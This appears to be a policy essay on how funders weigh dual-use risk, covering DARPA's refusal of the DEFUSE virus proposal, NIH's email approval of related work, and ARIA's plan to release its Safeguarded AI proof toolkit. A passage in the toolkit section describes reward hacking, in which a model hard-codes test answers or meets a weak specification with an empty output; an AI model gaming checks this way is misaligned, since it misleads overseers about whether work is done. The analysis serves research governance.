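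DARPA issued the call on 19 January, with brief abstracts due by 13 February and full proposals by 27 March, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DARPA Targets Animal-Based Viral Threats in New Solicitation for PREEMPT Program* (2018). Gimlett liked EcoHealth's abstract and encouraged the team to continue. He recalled that only the full proposal mentioned altering viruses in the laboratory, and by then DARPA's procedure allowed no more feedback. Short first-stage applications save time, but they describe a project's aims better than its methods, which may be the dangerous part.

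DARPA received about 30 full proposals and funded about five. Two of the three reviewers of DEFUSE rated it "selectable", meaning DARPA could fund all or part of it. Gimlett, who reviewed every proposal, also rated it selectable but did not recommend funding it. His superiors could have overruled him, but as far as he knew, DARPA never funded any part of it.

### Why DARPA refused

Gimlett gave the congressional staff three main reasons. The proposal did not discuss regulation or the ethical, legal and social issues. It did not explain how altering viruses would help predict natural jumps between species. EcoHealth had also replied that the rules on gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more infectious or harmful, did not apply to its work. Gimlett agreed that on a narrow reading they didn't, but he still wanted a plan for what the team would do if it came across something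 highly infectious, and the proposal had none.

Gimlett puts less weight on danger in the letter he wrote at the time, which Carr (2024) released for the Defense Department under freedom of information law. In it, Gimlett notes that the team had discussed risks to public health but had not assessed gain-of-function or dual-use risks. This criticism comes after he declines to recommend funding "for the above reasons". He says a plan for these risks should go into the contract if DARPA chose the project, and calls parts of the proposal "potentially fundable" if more money became available.

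Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth, told Congress that DARPA had turned the proposal down only for lack of money and had never suggested that safety was the reason. The letter lists several scientific weaknesses, so money was not the whole explanation. But Gimlett conceded that he had not used the word "safety", and he was speaking six years later, when people cared far more about such research. The missing plan probably counted against a proposal that already fitted the programme poorly. The case doesn't show whether Gimlett would have refused an otherwise excellent proposal that lacked such a plan.

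Gimlett's discretion still made a difference. It let him ask for a plan, which an official who only applied the rules would have had no grounds to do, and turn the project down without having to prove that it was dangerous. He also lost little by refusing, because he had some 30 other proposals to choose from.

### A committee that approved by email

Two years earlier, a group of NIH officials had to decide whether EcoHealth's plans for related work fell under a government suspension of funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know sued for the officials' emails and describes them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

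An NIH official sent the plans to more than a dozen colleagues on 30 June 2016. One senior member thought some of the work was "technically not covered" by the ban and that EcoHealth had the right safeguards for the rest. Several others then replied that they had no concerns. The NIH cleared the work on 7 July. One member then asked whether the agency needed to approve the laboratory in Wuhan, but the approval letter had already gone out.

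That letter required EcoHealth to stop and report at once if a virus grew much more than expected. A later progress report included a result that appears to have crossed that limit, and EcoHealth apparently did not stop or report it immediately. The US health department suspended the grant in 2024.

The two cases don't allow a fair comparison between one person and a panel, because the committee was interpreting a ban for a project that already had its grant, while Gimlett was choosing among new projects. The questions they asked seem to have mattered more than the number of people asking. The committee asked whether the rules applied, while Gimlett asked what the team would do if something went wrong. A panel could have asked that too, but its members can each assume that somebody else has checked, whereas a programme manager knows that the job is his. However, a manager who is too fond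 of a project may have nobody to contradict him.

A refusal also applies only to the funder that makes it. EcoHealth's NIH grant continued for years after DARPA turned DEFUSE down. Having several independent funders helps unusual projects survive, but it also helps dangerous ones, because only one funder has to approve them by mistake.

This suggests that funders should judge promise and danger by different rules. A funder looking for bold ideas should listen to the most enthusiastic reviewer, as ARPA-E's managers and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do, but it should start with the most worried reviewer when checking for danger. An agency could let one manager pick the projects but allow any reviewer to send a proposal for a separate risk review.

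### Would an open toolkit make AI safer?

The danger is harder to recognise in alignment research, because the same result can make an AI system both safer and more powerful. ARIA plans to release the toolkit from its Safeguarded AI programme for anyone to use. The toolkit helps AI agents write software and prove that it meets its specification. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, told ARIA in November 2025 that leading AI companies could use it to train their models in formal reasoning. He called this "a win-win", because models that are better at proofs would make the toolkit more useful.

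He argues that if companies rewarded proofs, models would have fewer chances to learn that cheating gets rewarded. Suppose a company trains a model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and rewards it if the program passes five tests. The model could earn the reward by storing the five right answers in the program. This wouldn't work if the model had to prove that the program sorts every possible list correctly.

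Cheating would become harder but not impossible. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is valid. Somebody has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the original numbers.

The argument against open release is that it could help AI companies train models for other purposes. This kind of training needs tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and a proof checker can mark an enormous number of them. The skills a model learns may carry over to mathematics, programming and planning in general, where nobody has written a specification for safe behaviour. Some of these skills may also help attackers, because a failed proof can reveal the exact input that makes a program misbehave, which is as useful for breaking into the program as for repairing it.

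### The precedent of human feedback

Alignment researchers have already had this argument about training AI systems with human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. They wanted a way to make AI systems do what people intend when nobody can write the goal down.

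OpenAI later used the method on language models. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, came out that November. The method made models more likely to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. It also made them much easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field.

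Critics think this left less time to solve the harder problems. Christiano argued in 2023 that companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, and that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how it failed. Neither side can prove what would have happened otherwise. But anyone could have predicted that companies would want models that do as customers ask, and a funder can look for that kind of demand in advance. Customers will also pay for software that provably works.

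### What would settle the question

The toolkit's effect on AI capabilities depends first on what companies would do without it. Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million award partly because he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. If he was right, an open toolkit will not speed up their progress much, but it can't be very useful to companies as training material either. Yet he suggested it might be "invaluable" to them. The more the toolkit improves models' training, the more seriously ARIA has to take the possibility that it speeds up AI.

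An experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on tasks from the toolkit and another on ordinary programming tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each. They could then compare how often each copy cheats and how well it does at unrelated work, including finding security flaws. If the copy trained on the toolkit cheated much less but otherwise performed about the same, that would favour releasing the toolkit. The results would be better than guessing, though they might not hold for a large model.

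Whether the toolkit should be released also depends on timing. Suppose that, without the toolkit, AI systems will be able to break into a power grid's software in 24 months, and engineers will finish replacing the software with a verified version in 36. The grid is exposed for a year. If the toolkit brings the attacks forward to month 22 and the replacement to month 28, the exposure falls to six months, and the release was worthwhile even though it helped the attackers too. But if the grid's operators are slow and finish in month 35, the exposure rises to 13 months. ARIA therefore has a stronger case for openness if it also helps operators install the verified software.

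The second version of the programme's thesis, by Dalrymple's successor Nora Ammann, lists the governance of these tools among its open research questions. Ammann asks how institutions can share the benefits and reduce the harms instead of leaving other people to bear the harms. ARIA had committed all the money for the tools by May 2026, so the answers can still influence how it releases them but will have little influence on whether it builds them.

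Other alignment funders face the same choice on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute's first-stage criteria for its Alignment Project in 2025 included things such as relevance, originality and feasibility, but not whether a project might speed up AI in general. At ARPA-H, Adam Russell added questions about how people might misuse a technology, which an alignment funder could easily adapt. For example, it could ask applicants which of their results an AI company would most want to put in a product, and what they would do if that result came before the safety benefit.

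### What the safeguards cost

A funder that goes ahead with dual-use research has four main ways to limit the harm.

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Cost in openness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside risk review | Probably weeks or months if thorough | Low, if the reviewers publish their reasons | Reviewers may check only whether the rules apply |
| Conditions in the contract | Some negotiation at the start | Depends on the conditions | The team usually has to report on itself |
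| Staged or restricted publication | Other researchers wait for the results | High | Nobody can take back what is already public |
| Power to stop the work | None until the funder uses it | None | The first result may be the harmful one |

The NIH committee finished its review in a week, but its members worked for the agency funding the research and relied heavily on the applicant's assurances. A review by outsiders would be slower, so the manager of an ARPA-style programme could minimise delay by requesting one only for the few proposals that raised a concern.

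Contract conditions work better with a manager who follows the project closely. DARPA's managers often talk to their teams every week or two, so they may hear of a worrying result long before the annual report. But managers leave, and a condition in the contract still binds the team after they do. Gimlett handed PREEMPT to a colleague soon after it started, and he left the agency in 2019 and returned as a deputy office director in January 2025, according to DARPA's *Jim Gimlett*.

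PREEMPT's awards ran for 24 months with an option for 18 more, so DARPA could also end a project by not taking up the option. That is easier than cancelling a contract, but two years is a long time to wait if the work is dangerous.

Restricting publication conflicts with funders' other goals. Inside Government Contracts reported that, in its PREEMPT call, DARPA expected teams to give it all their data and warned that it might ask to share the data publicly. But Gimlett also wanted plans for withholding dangerous findings. Secrecy would weaken Safeguarded AI's product, because people have more reason to trust a proof checker that anyone can inspect. ARIA could publish the checker immediately and withhold only the large collections of training tasks until it had measured their effect on models. The programme has planned for secrecy before, in its cancelled £18 million award for work under tight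 security.

### When a defence ministry pays

If a defence ministry funds the research, military use may be the purpose. In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for its programme *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. An AI system that resists tampering is safer for the soldiers who rely on it and more effective against their enemies. An alignment researcher might regard the second effect as harm, but a defence agency has no reason to screen it out, so researchers who object have to decide whether to take part before they apply.

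Defence funders also vet researchers. In 2018 Gimlett asked his superiors whether a PREEMPT team could include a Chinese partner, and they allowed it. DARPA now reviews senior staff for security risks on every basic research proposal that a programme manager recommends for funding, according to its *Grant Cooperative Agreements*. This may keep sensitive work away from a hostile government, but it adds a step before the award and may deter foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the small alignment field.

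Other countries may distrust the results too. Reeves and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2018 that a DARPA programme to protect crops using insects that carry modified viruses could look like an attempt to develop a weapon. The same research would arouse less suspicion if a health or agriculture ministry paid for it.

Unlike most civilian funders, a defence ministry can classify dangerous findings. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check how the agency handles risk. Gimlett had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed the Defense Department's permission to discuss DEFUSE with Congress. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2024) was still asking DARPA for information about the proposal six years after EcoHealth submitted it. Once the competition was over, DARPA could have published a short account of how it weighed the risks, leaving out the technical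 details. Other funders could then have used its reasoning when they received similar proposals.
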